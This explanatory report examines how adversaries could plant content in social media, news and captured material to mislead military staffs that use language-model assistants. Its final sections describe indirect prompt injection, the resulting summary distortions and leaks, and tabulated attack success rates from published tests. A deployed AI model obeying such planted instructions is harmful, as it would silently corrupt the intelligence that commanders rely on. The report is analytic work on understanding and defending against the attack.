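# Adversary manipulation of military language-model assistants through planted open-source content

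## How language-model assistants read open sources for military staffs

A language-model assistant is a system built on a large language model, like the one behind ChatGPT, that answers questions, summarises documents or drafts text. US forces took such assistants on deployment in 2024, and since December 2025 the US Department of Defense has offered one to its entire workforce of about three million. Staffs collect more text than their analysts can read, often in languages few of them speak, and much of an assistant's work is to summarise it in a page or less. A good deal of that text comes from places where an adversary can also post, such as social networks, news sites and online maps. Planted content is material that an adversary puts where the other side's people or machines will collect it. It can steer an assistant by containing instructions that the assistant follows, by supplying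 false claims, or by entering the training data of a later model.

### The model, its window and its search step

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train it by having it predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and adjusting the weights to reduce its errors. Further training on examples of good replies teaches the model to follow instructions and answer questions. The weights then stay fixed until the developers train it again.

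The model computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the tokens so far. The software picks one, adds it to the end, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. No step in this loop checks a sentence against facts outside the text.

The context window is all the text a model reads at once to produce an answer. In a military assistant it would typically hold the operator's standing instructions, the officer's question, any documents the officer attached and the reply so far, joined into one sequence of tokens. The largest commercial windows hold about a million tokens, or very roughly 750,000 English words. A staff collects far more text than that. Ten million posts of thirty words each, for example, come to 300 million words, about 400 times what such a window can hold.

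Retrieval deals with the mismatch by searching a collection and giving the model the passages closest to the question in wording or meaning. Engineers call this combination of search and language model retrieval-augmented generation. The answer then draws on the model's weights, which hold what it learned in training, and the passages in its context window. The weights hold nothing about an event last Tuesday in a small town, so an answer about it can be no better than the dozen or so passages the search returned.

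### What goes into the collection

Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is intelligence drawn from publicly available material such as social media, news, maps and commercial satellite imagery. Staffs also work through documents, phones, drives and messages captured or intercepted from an enemy. Both kinds of material arrive in bulk and mostly as text, so they are an obvious use for a language model. According to TechRepublic's *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*, Pentagon officials said that during the 2026 war with Iran, Claude turned dense reports and documents into summaries that analysts could review more quickly.

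In March 2025 the Guardian, with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals-intelligence unit, had trained its own language model on intercepted Palestinian phone calls and text messages. The unit wanted to question the model about people under surveillance. It was unclear whether the model was in use. The design matters here because the model takes in the other side's words through its training as well as its context window.

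### From a post to a decision

Suppose a resident of a town behind the front line posts on a social network, in local dialect, that lorries have been unloading at the old cold store since Tuesday. The route this post might take through a military staff is a composite. Most of its steps resemble ones described in reports about real systems, but none of those reports follows a single post from start to finish.

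First, a program belonging to the staff or a contractor collects posts that match a list of place names, accounts or keywords, and stores the text with the account name and the time. Machine translation then turns the dialect into English. The translation may be usable but still lose the spelling, slang and tone that would help a native reader judge whether the writer really lives in the town. It might also translate "cold store" as "depot", which sounds more military. Next, indexing software splits the text into passages and stores them in a searchable index. If four other accounts have copied the post, the index may contain five entries for it.

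Two days later an officer asks the assistant what the staff knows about enemy supply in the town. Retrieval returns twenty passages, including the five entries. The model writes a summary, which might include a line about local sources reporting increased logistics activity at a depot. One person's remark would then be attributed to "local sources", even though nobody has lied. Some systems link each line to the passages behind it so the officer can check them, but whether she does depends on her time and habits.

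An analyst now puts the line into an intelligence report. It will probably have to move from an unclassified network to a classified one to reach the people who plan operations. *Closing the Sensor-to-Shooter Gap, One Dynamis Serial at a Time*, from the US military media service DVIDS, describes a Marine Corps event in which systems received data at the unclassified level and sent it on "at machine speeds" to more highly classified ones. Reporting is also getting faster. Capt. Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said in November 2026 that an agent his team had built (a model that carries out a chain of steps by itself) cut one spot-report process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. Security staff for the football World Cup used the tool. Hetrick's figure covers only time, so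 it is unclear how much of the roughly 18 minutes saved had been spent on checking.

A target nomination is a proposal to consider a person, place or object for attack. A competent staff would be unlikely to nominate the cold store based only on one line in a report. It would look for satellite images, fly a drone over the site and search the intercepts. But the line may be why anyone looked there, and it may influence what the drone operator thinks the lorries are.

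Staff then vet the nominated target by checking whether the intelligence behind it is accurate. US joint doctrine separates vetting from validation, which covers whether an attack would be lawful and would serve the commander's aims. A vetting officer has to read the original posts to see that four of them are copies of the fifth, because the summary doesn't show it. The commander then decides and is responsible for the decision. Lt. Gen. Karen Gibson, formerly director of intelligence at US Central Command, told a panel, Military Times reported, that responsibility will rest with a commander somewhere, and never with a machine or a software engineer.

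### Three deployments

The Marines' use in 2024 is the best documented case of an assistant reading open sources for a commander. The 15th Marine Expeditionary Unit, a crisis-response force that spent much of that year aboard ships in the Pacific, had a tool from Vannevar Labs, a US defence technology company. Capt. Kristin Enzenauer, a space operations officer in the unit, told DefenseScoop (*Marines use generative AI tech during long deployment to the Pacific*) that the tool searched foreign media for every mention of the unit and produced a summary, which officers presented to the commanders "probably biweekly". Another officer, Maj. Victor Castro, said that the unit also used generative AI to summarise situation reports, on both classified and unclassified systems. *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military* (O'Donnell 2025, MIT Technology Review) described the deployment as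 a test run in which the Marines used the technology both to collect and to interpret intelligence. The media summaries covered a fairly harmless subject, how foreign outlets portrayed the unit. Neither officer gave DefenseScoop a figure for how often the summaries were wrong.

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose portal, is much larger. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). On 31 August 2026 the department added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and a government version of Grok (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). All three are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data. Some managers press their staff to use the portal. One official told DefenseScoop that staff may not bring him a product that they have not run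 through AI at least once.

Planted content could reach GenAI.mil through the web pages it uses to answer questions. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot You've Probably Never Heard* reports that the Pentagon's announcement praised Gemini's retrieval system for "grounding" results against cached Google search results, which are stored copies of web pages, to prevent invented answers. Some service members complained that this default could corrupt the integrity of their data. Retrieved pages do give a model something firmer to work from than its weights, but if the description is accurate, they also let people who publish ordinary web pages put text into the context window of a military assistant. Savage Minds' *Perilous Surrender*, a commentator's essay and a weaker source, mentions an "Offline Search capability" with citations in ChatGPT Mil but does not explain whose pages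 that search covers.

The Maven Smart System, which the US data-analytics company Palantir built for the Pentagon, is the deployment closest to the choice of targets. Military Times says the platform merges satellite imagery, drone feeds, radar data and signals intelligence, classifies targets and recommends weapons. It also says that Claude, the model made by the US company Anthropic, ranked targets by strategic importance inside Maven during the Iran war and drafted legal justifications for the strikes, though it names no source for that detail. McNamee, relaying the Washington Post's sources for Capital Brief, also mentions target prioritisation as a function of Maven with Claude embedded in it. Scientific American describes a narrower role, in which Claude summarises information and "can't pull a trigger". These accounts differ less than they seem to, because a ranking or a summary can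 determine which targets a hurried officer examines first.

MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report from October 2026, comes closest to describing a workflow. According to the BBC's sources, analysts use Maven to organise visual data such as satellite images and drone footage, and that data then went to Claude and other language models for tasks that included identifying potential targets. One source said officials often used the technology to compile one-page briefs for their superiors, but that source had seen a demonstration by Palantir, which is weaker evidence than observing a staff at work.

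Vendors sell these assistants on speed. According to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, claims that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. That would average about fourteen seconds of the planner's time per strike. This is a vendor's claim and covers only planning, so vetting may take as long as before.

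None of these accounts lists social media or news among Maven's inputs. Content from a public post could reach a Maven target list through the parts that are known, but no reporter has described this happening. The errors on record have a different origin. After a US missile hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab, for instance, former officials blamed stale data that people had curated.

The models inside Maven have changed since the first strikes on Iran. In February 2026 Claude was the first and only big commercial model on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), while ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok served unclassified users. Anthropic refused to allow the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The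 Pentagon has since told reporters that it has "ceased the use of Anthropic products", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*.

Accounts differ on when Claude left Maven. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". Several people told the BBC that Claude was still in use, including in operations against Iran, until about the end of that month. Michael had reason to present the change as finished, and most of the BBC's sources were anonymous, so the date remains uncertain. It is clearer that Claude has been replaced. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports Sankar's statement that the replacement is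 complete and had no operational impact. He names models from xAI, OpenAI and Google as the successors, along with open-weight models (ones anybody can download and run) such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

This turnover limits how much past tests can show about how easily planted text could mislead these systems. According to Scientific American, every AI model fails in its own ways. A test that Claude passed in the spring is weak evidence about whichever model an analyst is using by the autumn.

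### Who can write to the sources

Some assistants answer from a closed collection of documents. According to MeriTalk, Staff Sgt. Star, a chatbot for US Army recruiters, draws on a curated set of approved Army procedures and system guidance. An outsider who wanted to change its answers would have to get past the Army's editors. An assistant that searches the web or a feed of foreign posts lacks that protection, and its exposure to planted content depends on which sources it uses.

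| Source type | Who can write to it | How easily an adversary can do so | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | Anyone with an account | Very easily, within minutes and at almost no cost | Platforms remove some false accounts, often late |
| News sites | Reporters and editors; outsiders through press releases, tips and comments | Easily on a site of the adversary's own; with difficulty in an established newspaper | Editorial checks, where the outlet has any |
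| Wikipedia | Almost anyone, for most articles | Easily, though the change may not last | Volunteers revert bad edits and lock disputed pages |
| Public registers and maps | Governments, and the owners and companies that file entries; volunteers on open maps such as OpenStreetMap | Very easily for a state in its own registers; fairly easily on open maps; harder in another state's registers | Filing rules, and other volunteers who know the place |
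| Captured documents, phones and messages | The enemy, who wrote nearly all of it | Easily as to the content; the hard part is getting a particular item captured and believed | Analysts compare it with other captured items |
| A force's own sensors | Nobody outside the force, short of a break-in to its networks | Hardly at all as text; an adversary can still alter the scene with decoys, camouflage or jamming | Several kinds of sensor on the same place |

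## What military deception and denial are, and whether a model can be deceived

Armies were planting false material for each other's intelligence staffs long before any software read it. The US doctrine publication *Military Deception* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2012) defines deception as actions that deliberately mislead enemy decision-makers and so cause them to act, or fail to act, in ways that help the deceiver's mission. The second requirement is the more demanding one, because a general may believe a false story and still do exactly what he had planned, which gains the deceiver nothing.

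Denial means keeping true information from an enemy by hiding, blocking or burying it. A deceiver usually needs denial as well, because a false story about an attack in the south won't last long if the enemy can watch the real army gathering in the north.

### Hiding the real and showing the false

In 1982 Barton Whaley, an American scholar of deception, published a list of six tricks, which EUvsDisinfo, the European Union's project on Russian disinformation, has used to explain propaganda. Three of them hide something real and three show something false. Applied to the cold store where lorries have been unloading, they might look like this:

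| Trick | What the deceiver does | Example from war | With posts about the cold store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | Makes the real thing invisible | Camouflage nets over guns | Unloads at night and keeps residents off social media |
| Repackaging | Disguises the real thing as something else | Ukrainian units moving towards Kursk in 2024 as if for training | Has accounts describe the lorries as food deliveries |
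| Dazzling | Confuses the observer about the real thing | False signals that overload enemy sensors | Puts out hundreds of contradictory posts about the lorries |
| Mimicking | Makes a false thing copy a real one | Inflatable tanks | Runs accounts that copy residents' dialect and habits |
| Inventing | Creates a false thing with no original | The largely fictitious US army group in England before D-Day | Sets up a local news site for the town |
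| Decoying | Draws attention elsewhere | Marines waiting off Kuwait in 1991 | Fills the feeds with activity in another town |

Dazzling, which floods a reader with irrelevant material, can be harder to notice when a machine does the reading. An analyst who goes through posts one by one loses time to the irrelevant ones, but she can see how many there are. An assistant whose search step returns twenty passages might return twenty about the cold store's opening hours and miss the one about lorries. The officer would then receive a tidy summary with no sign that anything was missing.

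The American theorists Donald Daniel and Katherine Herbig classified deceptions by their effect on the victim's certainty. *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) calls the two kinds A-type and M-type. A-type deception increases ambiguity by giving the victim several plausible stories, so he hesitates or spreads his forces thinly. M-type deception misleads by making one wrong story attractive until the victim stops doubting it. The U.S. Army's *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019) describes the victim of M-type deception as "especially certain and very wrong". It also rates M-type deception as harder to plan, because the planner has to know a lot about how the enemy gathers and weighs information.

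An assistant could turn one kind of deception into the other. Asked to summarize ten conflicting posts in one paragraph, a model might report only the most common version. The staff would then be more certain than the deceiver intended, and perhaps certain of the truth. A different model, or the same one with different instructions, might list the disagreements, as an A-type deceiver would want, but the deceiver can't count on either result.

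### How planners build a deception

The victim of a deception sees something, draws a conclusion, and acts, a sequence US manuals shorten to "see-think-do". US planners work through it backwards. They start with the action they want, ask what the enemy commander would have to think to choose it, and then decide what to show him and what to hide.

Small Wars Journal's *Deception on the Transparent Battlefield* (2025) applies this method to the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition wanted Saddam Hussein to keep his best troops facing Kuwait while two corps swung through the desert to the west. He would do that if he expected a direct assault on Kuwait, partly by sea. The coalition therefore used fake radio traffic, inflatable decoys and landing rehearsals to mislead Iraqi intelligence, and its commanding general boasted about his Marines to the press. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, nearly 17,000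 Marines waited aboard ships, and the threat of a landing tied down at least seven Iraqi divisions.

Iraqi collectors noticed extra fuel convoys, bridging equipment and new camps west of Kuwait, but the leadership explained these away as routine rotations or exercises, and the plan still worked. Planners call true signs that contradict a deception "competing observables".

The Iraqi reaction fits Magruder's principle, which holds that it is generally easier to reinforce a belief the victim already holds than to change it. The principle is named after John Magruder, a Confederate general in the American Civil War who encouraged his opponent, George McClellan, to keep overestimating the size of the army he faced. The U.S. Army also cites D-Day as an example, because Hitler and his advisers already expected the invasion near Calais and the Allies reinforced that expectation.

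An assistant's search step may make this principle apply more strongly, because the results depend on the question, and the question reflects what the officer expects. If she asks for evidence of enemy supply in the town, the search will favour posts about supply, including planted ones, over posts about a fruit market. A neutral question would help a little, but officers in a hurry tend to ask about whatever they already suspect.

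R. V. Jones, the physicist who ran British scientific intelligence in the Second World War, identified the deceiver's main difficulty as sustaining a fake across several channels. An inflatable tank may look right in a photograph, for example, but it has no warm engine for an infrared camera to pick up. In the Army's version, deception gets harder as the victim gains more channels for confirming the real situation, but the victim is also more likely to believe a story planted in many of them. The planner therefore has to block some channels and leave others open to carry the story.

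The manuals call these channels conduits. A conduit may be a spy, a satellite, a newspaper or open-source intelligence. The deceiver rarely addresses the commander directly, and instead feeds information to a conduit and expects it to be passed on. A filter is a point along the way where somebody combines, condenses or slants the information. Planners study filters closely because a filter can change a story considerably.

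### A planted briefcase and a disputed press statement

In April 1943, as part of Operation Mincemeat, a British submarine released a corpse off the Spanish coast. The body wore the uniform of a Royal Marines officer, and the briefcase with it held letters implying that the Allies would land in Greece and Sardinia, when they were preparing to invade Sicily. The Spanish authorities, officially neutral, let German intelligence copy the letters, and the copies reached Berlin. According to the Center for Security Policy Studies' *From Operation Mincemeat to Social Media Deceit*, a short student essay, the invasion of Sicily went faster and cost fewer lives than the planners had projected. It is hard to tell how much the briefcase contributed, because it was one part of a wider deception that included an invented army in the eastern Mediterranean.

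Mincemeat followed most of the rules above. Hitler already worried about a landing in the Balkans, so the letters matched his fears. The other deceptions supplied a second and third channel. The Germans also had to work for the letters, through Spanish contacts and careful handling of the envelopes. The U.S. Army advises that people tend to trust information they have earned more than information they are handed.

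The same advice can make people reject the truth. Early in the war, a German aircraft came down in Belgium carrying genuine plans to attack Belgium and the Netherlands. According to the Army's account, the Belgians thought the papers had been planted because they believed no one would be careless enough to lose real ones.

In both cases, much of the evidence about the papers lay in how they were found. An assistant that summarises captured documents receives their text, but it has no basis for judging whether a find is too good to be true unless somebody also enters where each document was found and how easily.

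The second case is a public statement made during the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021. Shortly after midnight on 14 May, the Israeli army told foreign journalists in English that its air and ground troops were attacking in the Gaza Strip. Several large news organisations reported a ground invasion. About two hours later the army clarified that no troops had entered. In the meantime its aircraft had heavily bombed the tunnel network under Gaza.

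Israeli media reported that the statement was a ruse, and that the army expected news of an invasion to send Hamas fighters into the tunnels, where the bombs would kill them. The army denied this. Lt. Col. Jonathan Conricus, its spokesman for the foreign press, said the statement was an internal mistake made on a confused night. The timing supports the media's account, since the false report arrived just when it would have been most useful. But ground forces were firing into Gaza from the Israeli side of the border, so a badly worded sentence is also a plausible cause. Nobody outside the army has been able to prove either account.

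Whichever account is true, a summary of foreign media made at one o'clock that morning could have listed several respected outlets all reporting an invasion. This would have looked like strong agreement between channels, although the outlets were all relying on the same statement. The Associated Press, which telephoned officials and had reporters inside Gaza, concluded that there was no invasion and did not report one. It had its own channel, which is the protection Jones described.

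The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise US forces to keep deception out of the information they give the public, because deceiving people would lose their trust. If the ruse account is right, the Israeli army sacrificed some public trust for the sake of one night's bombing.

### Whether a model can be the target

US doctrine suggests a simple argument about language-model assistants:

Premise 1: Deception aims at a person with the authority to make a decision.

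Premise 2: An assistant that summarises or translates makes no such decision.

Conclusion: The assistant is a conduit, and the target of the deception is the officer or commander who relies on it.

Both manuals support the first premise, stating that an enemy's intelligence and surveillance system is normally the conduit for deception and not its target. Their term "filter" describes the assistant more exactly, since a program that gathers twenty posts and condenses them into a paragraph works much like a staff officer who writes the morning summary.

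A model that ranks targets makes the second premise harder to defend. Some accounts of the Maven system describe a model doing this during the war with Iran. Such a model has no authority to approve a strike, so under the doctrine it still isn't the target of the deception. But suppose it ranks sixty sites and the staff has time to study ten. A deceiver who can move his depot from sixth place to sixtieth has protected it without having to convince anyone that it isn't a depot. The officers would hold just one false belief, that the top ten sites are the ones most worth their time.

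Army doctrine requires planners to ask whether an "intermediate-level decision maker" is in the conduit, and whether that affects the story. The phrase presumably meant a subordinate commander, but a ranking model has a similar role when nobody reads the items below its cut-off. The commander is still the person the deceiver must influence, but the model's ranking may have determined the outcome before the matter reaches the commander.

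It is harder to say whether text that only a machine reads counts as deception. A web page can contain text that a browser never displays but that a program collecting the page still copies. If an adversary planted that text, it may steer a summary without the officer ever seeing it. Hidden text can look absurd to a person because only the summary has to be believable, whereas the letters in Mincemeat had to look authentic to suspicious Germans, down to the personal tone between two generals.

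An assistant splits the "see" step in two, because the model receives the planted text and the officer sees the model's summary. The officer still ends up with the false belief, and if she acts on it to her side's disadvantage, the definition of deception fits. The nearest historical parallel is the double agent. The British captured the German spies in Britain and used them to send reports to Germany, where intelligence officers read the enemy's words under the name of a source they trusted. An assistant with planted text in its context window may pass an adversary's words to an officer in a similar way, although, unlike a double agent, it has not been recruited and has no loyalty to betray.

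Whether the model itself has been deceived depends on how deception is defined. In the weaker sense, which does not require beliefs, a model is deceived when an adversary arranges its input so that it produces a false output. Machines have been open to this kind of deception for decades. The Army's definition of electromagnetic deception covers misleading signals aimed at enemy weapons as well as enemy people, and Ryan and Singer likewise describe deception as aimed at the human mind, the machines people rely on, or both. The fuller sense requires a belief, and an interest that the false belief can damage. A language model probably has neither in the relevant way, but a military planner does not need to settle the question.

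The second premise is false for a weapon that chooses and attacks its own targets, and the machine replaces the commander as the target of deception. In the thesis *Negative, suppression is VOID*, the US Marine officer Strom (2021) argues that troops facing autonomous weapons will have to learn to deceive them, because suppressing fire won't frighten machines. An assistant that sends messages or files reports by itself is an intermediate case, since it can take a harmful step before anyone has formed a belief.

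### Whether the threat is new

Much of the recent military writing on deceiving AI describes familiar tricks. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that China's army trains troops in "counter-AI warfare". They learn to change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, to feed junk or poisoned data to an opponent's systems, and to swamp its computers with noise. These methods include what Whaley called repackaging and dazzling.

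In a 2020 article in The Forge, an Australian defence journal, Jacob Simpson proposed gradually exposing an enemy's AI to false patterns of activity until it classified abnormal behaviour as normal. The Germans did much the same to British radar operators in 1942. They jammed the sets at the same time every day until the operators blamed the weather, and then sailed three warships out of Brest.

Neither the Chinese programme nor Simpson's proposal deals mainly with language-model assistants. Simpson had in mind a system that fuses many kinds of sensor data and predicts enemy moves. Lievisse Adriaanse (2024), in the master's thesis *Hiring a Hackable Colleague*, criticises research on fooling military AI for concentrating on weapons, although armed forces more often use AI for intelligence work. Still, these writings support the view that the threat is an old kind of deception aimed at a new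 reader. Staffs have long relied on people who translate, clip and summarise, and deceivers have long written with those people in mind. DeMarco (2025), in *The Dialectic of Deception*, describes the Soviet idea of reflexive control as feeding an enemy premises that lead him to choose what suits the deceiver. That idea applies unchanged to an assistant's sources.

Those who think the threat is new can point to three differences. One is that an adversary can give a model orders in the text it reads. A German officer who found the sentence "report that the landing will be in Greece" among the Mincemeat letters would have known they were fake. A model may obey such a sentence, because instructions and evidence reach it as the same kind of text. No human intermediary has quite this weakness, since even a translator who takes the enemy's orders must first be found and bribed.

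Another difference is that many staffs share a model. Two intelligence officers who read the same forged letter may disagree about it, but two headquarters using the same model may make the same mistake on the same day. Relying on one model also weakens the protection Jones described. Posts, news reports and captured messages may be independent when they arrive, but if one model summarizes them all, a plant in one could distort its summary of the others. Newspapers shared an error in 2021 when they repeated one army statement, but the scale is larger with models, since GenAI.mil alone serves more than half of the Pentagon's workforce.

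The third difference is that an adversary can rehearse the deception, which the planners of Mincemeat could not do with the German high command. Simpson suggested testing deceptions on a simulated copy of an enemy's system, provided that one could learn enough about how the enemy had built it. That condition was hard to meet in 2020, but the Pentagon now uses open-weight models, and models from companies that also sell commercial versions. An adversary can privately test a passage a thousand times on a similar model and keep the wording that works best.

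Rehearsal gives the adversary a real advantage, but it shows him only how a similar model treats a passage that is already in its context window. He doesn't learn whether the staff collected the post, whether the search returned it, which instructions the staff gave the model, what else was in the window, or whether an analyst struck out the line. Suppose, with invented figures, that the staff collects half of such posts, the search returns three in ten of those, half of the resulting lines get past the analyst, and one in five of the survivors affects a decision. If rehearsal raises the model's chance of repeating the claim from 30 to 90 per cent, the chance of success for one post triples but remains small, rising from about 0.5 per cent to about 1.4 per cent.

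Planted text is easy to produce, so the adversary could make a hundred attempts. The chance that at least one succeeded would be about three in four if the attempts were independent, but they wouldn't be, because the same search, the same model and perhaps the same analyst would handle all of them. A hundred similar posts might also reveal the deception, and the adversary's own intelligence staff may collect them. The Army warns planners to keep the false information they create out of their own commander's reports, which is harder when that information is on the open web and both sides use software to read it.

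The deceiver also has to find out whether the deception is working. The U.S. Army tells planners to decide in advance which signs would show that the enemy has accepted, rejected or countered the story, so that the commander can continue, adjust or stop. Before the Normandy landings, the Allies learned from decoded German messages that German troops were still in Norway, where one of the deceptions was meant to keep them. Someone who plants a web page has no comparable source unless he has also broken into the other side's communications. He may see that some program fetched the page, but if the enemy then shells the wrong building, he can't easily tell whether his page was the reason. And if the enemy's staff has changed models since his rehearsals, as the Pentagon did in 2026 when it replaced Claude, he may not learn of it until long afterwards.

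Feedback matters most to an adversary who wants a particular decision at a particular time. An adversary who wants a staff to distrust its assistant has an easier task. Simpson considered this loss of trust the central aim of a strategy against enemy AI, and thought a single successful deception might be enough to cause it. The adversary could reveal the plant himself, and if the staff then stopped using the assistant, he might well learn of it from the trade press.

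## Planted instructions that the model obeys

A planted instruction is text that an adversary leaves where an assistant will read it, telling the model what to do. Computer-security researchers call this technique indirect prompt injection. Greshake, Endres and colleagues gave the first systematic account of it in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). Until then, most researchers had thought of prompt injection as direct, meaning that the user tries to get a chatbot to break its rules. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that people who have never used a chatbot can give it instructions through the web pages and emails it reads. They showed this on Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which acted on web-page text that the person viewing the page couldn't see.

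Civilians soon began planting instructions for language models. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) reports that in March 2023 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan showed how hidden text on a personal web page could make Bing produce false information. Job applicants put white text on a white background in their CVs to sway screening software, and some scientists hid instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts.

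Indirect injection lets more people attack a military staff's assistant than direct injection does. Typing orders into the assistant requires a login on the staff's network, but planting them requires only an account on a social network from which the staff collects information.

Planted instructions tell the model what to do, whereas planted evidence only makes false claims. Suppose an account falsely posts that the lorries at the cold store are carrying flour. If the search returns twenty passages, that post is only one of them, and the model may well report the disagreement. But if the post also tells software how to treat reports about the cold store, and the model obeys, that one post determines how the summary treats the other nineteen passages, including the true ones.

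Planted instructions and planted false claims can overlap. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes early attacks as direct commands edited into a Wikipedia article. As models got better at ignoring those, attackers turned to social engineering, such as a friendly business email that mentions in passing that the assistant is already authorised to take the next step. One example from 2025 worked half the time in testing. Its key sentence is a false claim that has the effect of an order.

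### Orders and data in one stream

Databases once had a similar weakness. In an SQL injection, named after the language programs use to query databases, an attacker types a database command into a web form, and a poorly written program passes it to the database, which runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

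In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that language models do not separate data from instructions. A model only predicts the next token, he writes, and any part of its context window can change the probabilities of what comes next.

Developers use special tokens to mark where the operator's instructions end and a retrieved document begins, and they train the model further on examples to favour the instructions over the document. But the markers are also tokens, and the training produces only a preference, which is strong in some models and weak in others, so a model can still treat a sentence in a document as an order.

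An absolute rule against letting documents influence a model would be hard to write. A summariser has to let documents affect its answer, and some users want a model to follow instructions it finds, for example when they ask it to work through the to-do list in an email.

David C therefore prefers an older security term, the confused deputy, for a program that has authority and can be tricked into using it for someone who has none. Programmers can usually fix such a program, but he thinks a language model is "inherently confusable" and that developers should plan for attacks that succeed.

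### What an obeyed instruction could do to a summary

Greshake and colleagues listed wrong summaries, hidden sources, planted claims, stolen data and simple disruption among the possible results. For the officer who asked about enemy supply in the town, they would look roughly like this:

| Effect | What the officer would receive | Does the attack need a way out of the network? |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | A summary of enemy supply that never mentions the lorries | No |
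| Downgrading | The lorries as an unconfirmed rumour in the last line | No |
| Reframing | The lorries as food deliveries, with true details chosen to fit | No |
| Assertion | A line that the depot has moved to another town | No |
| Disruption | Garbled text, a refusal or no summary | No |
| Leak | An ordinary summary, while her question or her documents go to the adversary | Yes |

A leak needs an outgoing channel, such as an email, a web request or a link that the officer clicks. Disconnecting a network from the internet removes nearly all of these. The US Army has awarded contracts worth at least $11 million for Ask Sage, a tool that isolates Army data from user prompts and outside sources. Liav Caspi, a former member of the Israeli military's cyberwarfare unit who now runs a security company, told Defense News that an injected model in such a system would be like an insider shut in one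 room, unable to carry anything out.

The comparison to an insider in a closed room works for leaks, but the model may still be writing the morning brief. When a staff moves collected text up to a closed network, any planted sentences move with it. Five of the six effects in the table need no reply to the adversary and are complete once the officer has read the summary, so sealing the network does not keep the summary accurate.

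Omission is probably the hardest of these to notice. Greshake and colleagues also saw models run further searches for evidence supporting a planted claim and display sources selectively. They expected the danger to be greatest when users can't easily check the answer, as with foreign languages or very long documents. Handling such material is among the main reasons to give a military staff an assistant.

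If allied forces share models, the damage could spread beyond one headquarters. *Exploring Potential Prompt Injection Attacks in Federated Military LLMs and Their Mitigation* (2025) warns that one injection might affect every system in such a network, though this is a possibility and not an observed event.

### Measured success rates

The published experiment most like a staff assistant's work comes from corporate security, where companies use language models to summarise logs, the records that computers keep of visits and logins. An intruder's actions create some of those records, much as an enemy writes the messages on a phone that he later loses. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* tested such a summariser on collections of 10, 50 or 100 log entries. The researchers planted an instruction in the collection, using one entry, several copies of it, or one entry disguised as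 a security event, and then asked for a summary of suspicious events. They counted a success when the summary directed the analyst to a contact address that the attacker had chosen.

Five small open-weight models each went through the nine combinations 50 times, which makes 2,250 runs. The attack succeeded in 362 of them. That is an attack success rate (the share of attempts in which an attack achieved its stated goal) of 16.1 per cent, but the average covers very different results:

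| Entries in the collection | One planted entry | Several copies | One entry dressed as a security event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.4% | 13.6% | 55.6% |
| 50 | 0%, though the search returned it every time | 14.0% | 0%; the search never returned it |
| 100 | 0%; the search never returned it | 1.2%, though the search returned it every time | 0%, though the search returned it every time |

Two of the zeros do not measure the models' behaviour, because the planted entry never reached the context window. Excluding those two conditions raises the average to about 21 per cent. Oddly, the search found the dressed-up entry among 100 logs but missed it among 50, which suggests that the particular filler entries mattered. In the smallest collection, multiple copies were less effective than a single entry, perhaps because repetition made the text look like noise.

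The top row matters most for a staff, because a question about one town over two days may leave only a handful of relevant posts, which is closer to 10 entries than to 100. The rates also differed a great deal between models, from 26.4 per cent for Qwen 2.5 7B to 2.4 per cent for Phi-3 Mini. Emerging Evaluations Project cautions against choosing the most resistant model on that basis alone, since a model may resist planted orders because it is bad at following any orders. The models were small and old by 2026 standards, the attack had a single goal, and the operator's prompt did not warn about instructions in the logs.

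Some newer and larger models do far better, at least against an attack that doesn't change. In Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the US developer Reflection compared its model Beam with ten other open-weight models on two sets of simulated tasks, adapted from public benchmarks in which a model uses tools on a person's behalf. Each attacked run contained one planted message that posed as the user and asked the model to do something else first, such as forwarding a security code to an outsider. Reflection ran every model with and without a short policy in the operator's instructions, to the effect that retrieved text is data and never a source of orders. The table gives the attack success rate on the first set of tasks and then on the second for six of the eleven:

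| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% / 0.2% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 1.2% / 4.6% | 0.3% / 2.3% |
| Beam | 3.1% / 3.6% | 0.3% / 0.0% |
| Muse Glimmer | 3.0% / 17.0% | 0.0% / 0.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% / 38.6% | 5.2% / 11.6% |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% / 45.4% | 1.1% / 4.6% |

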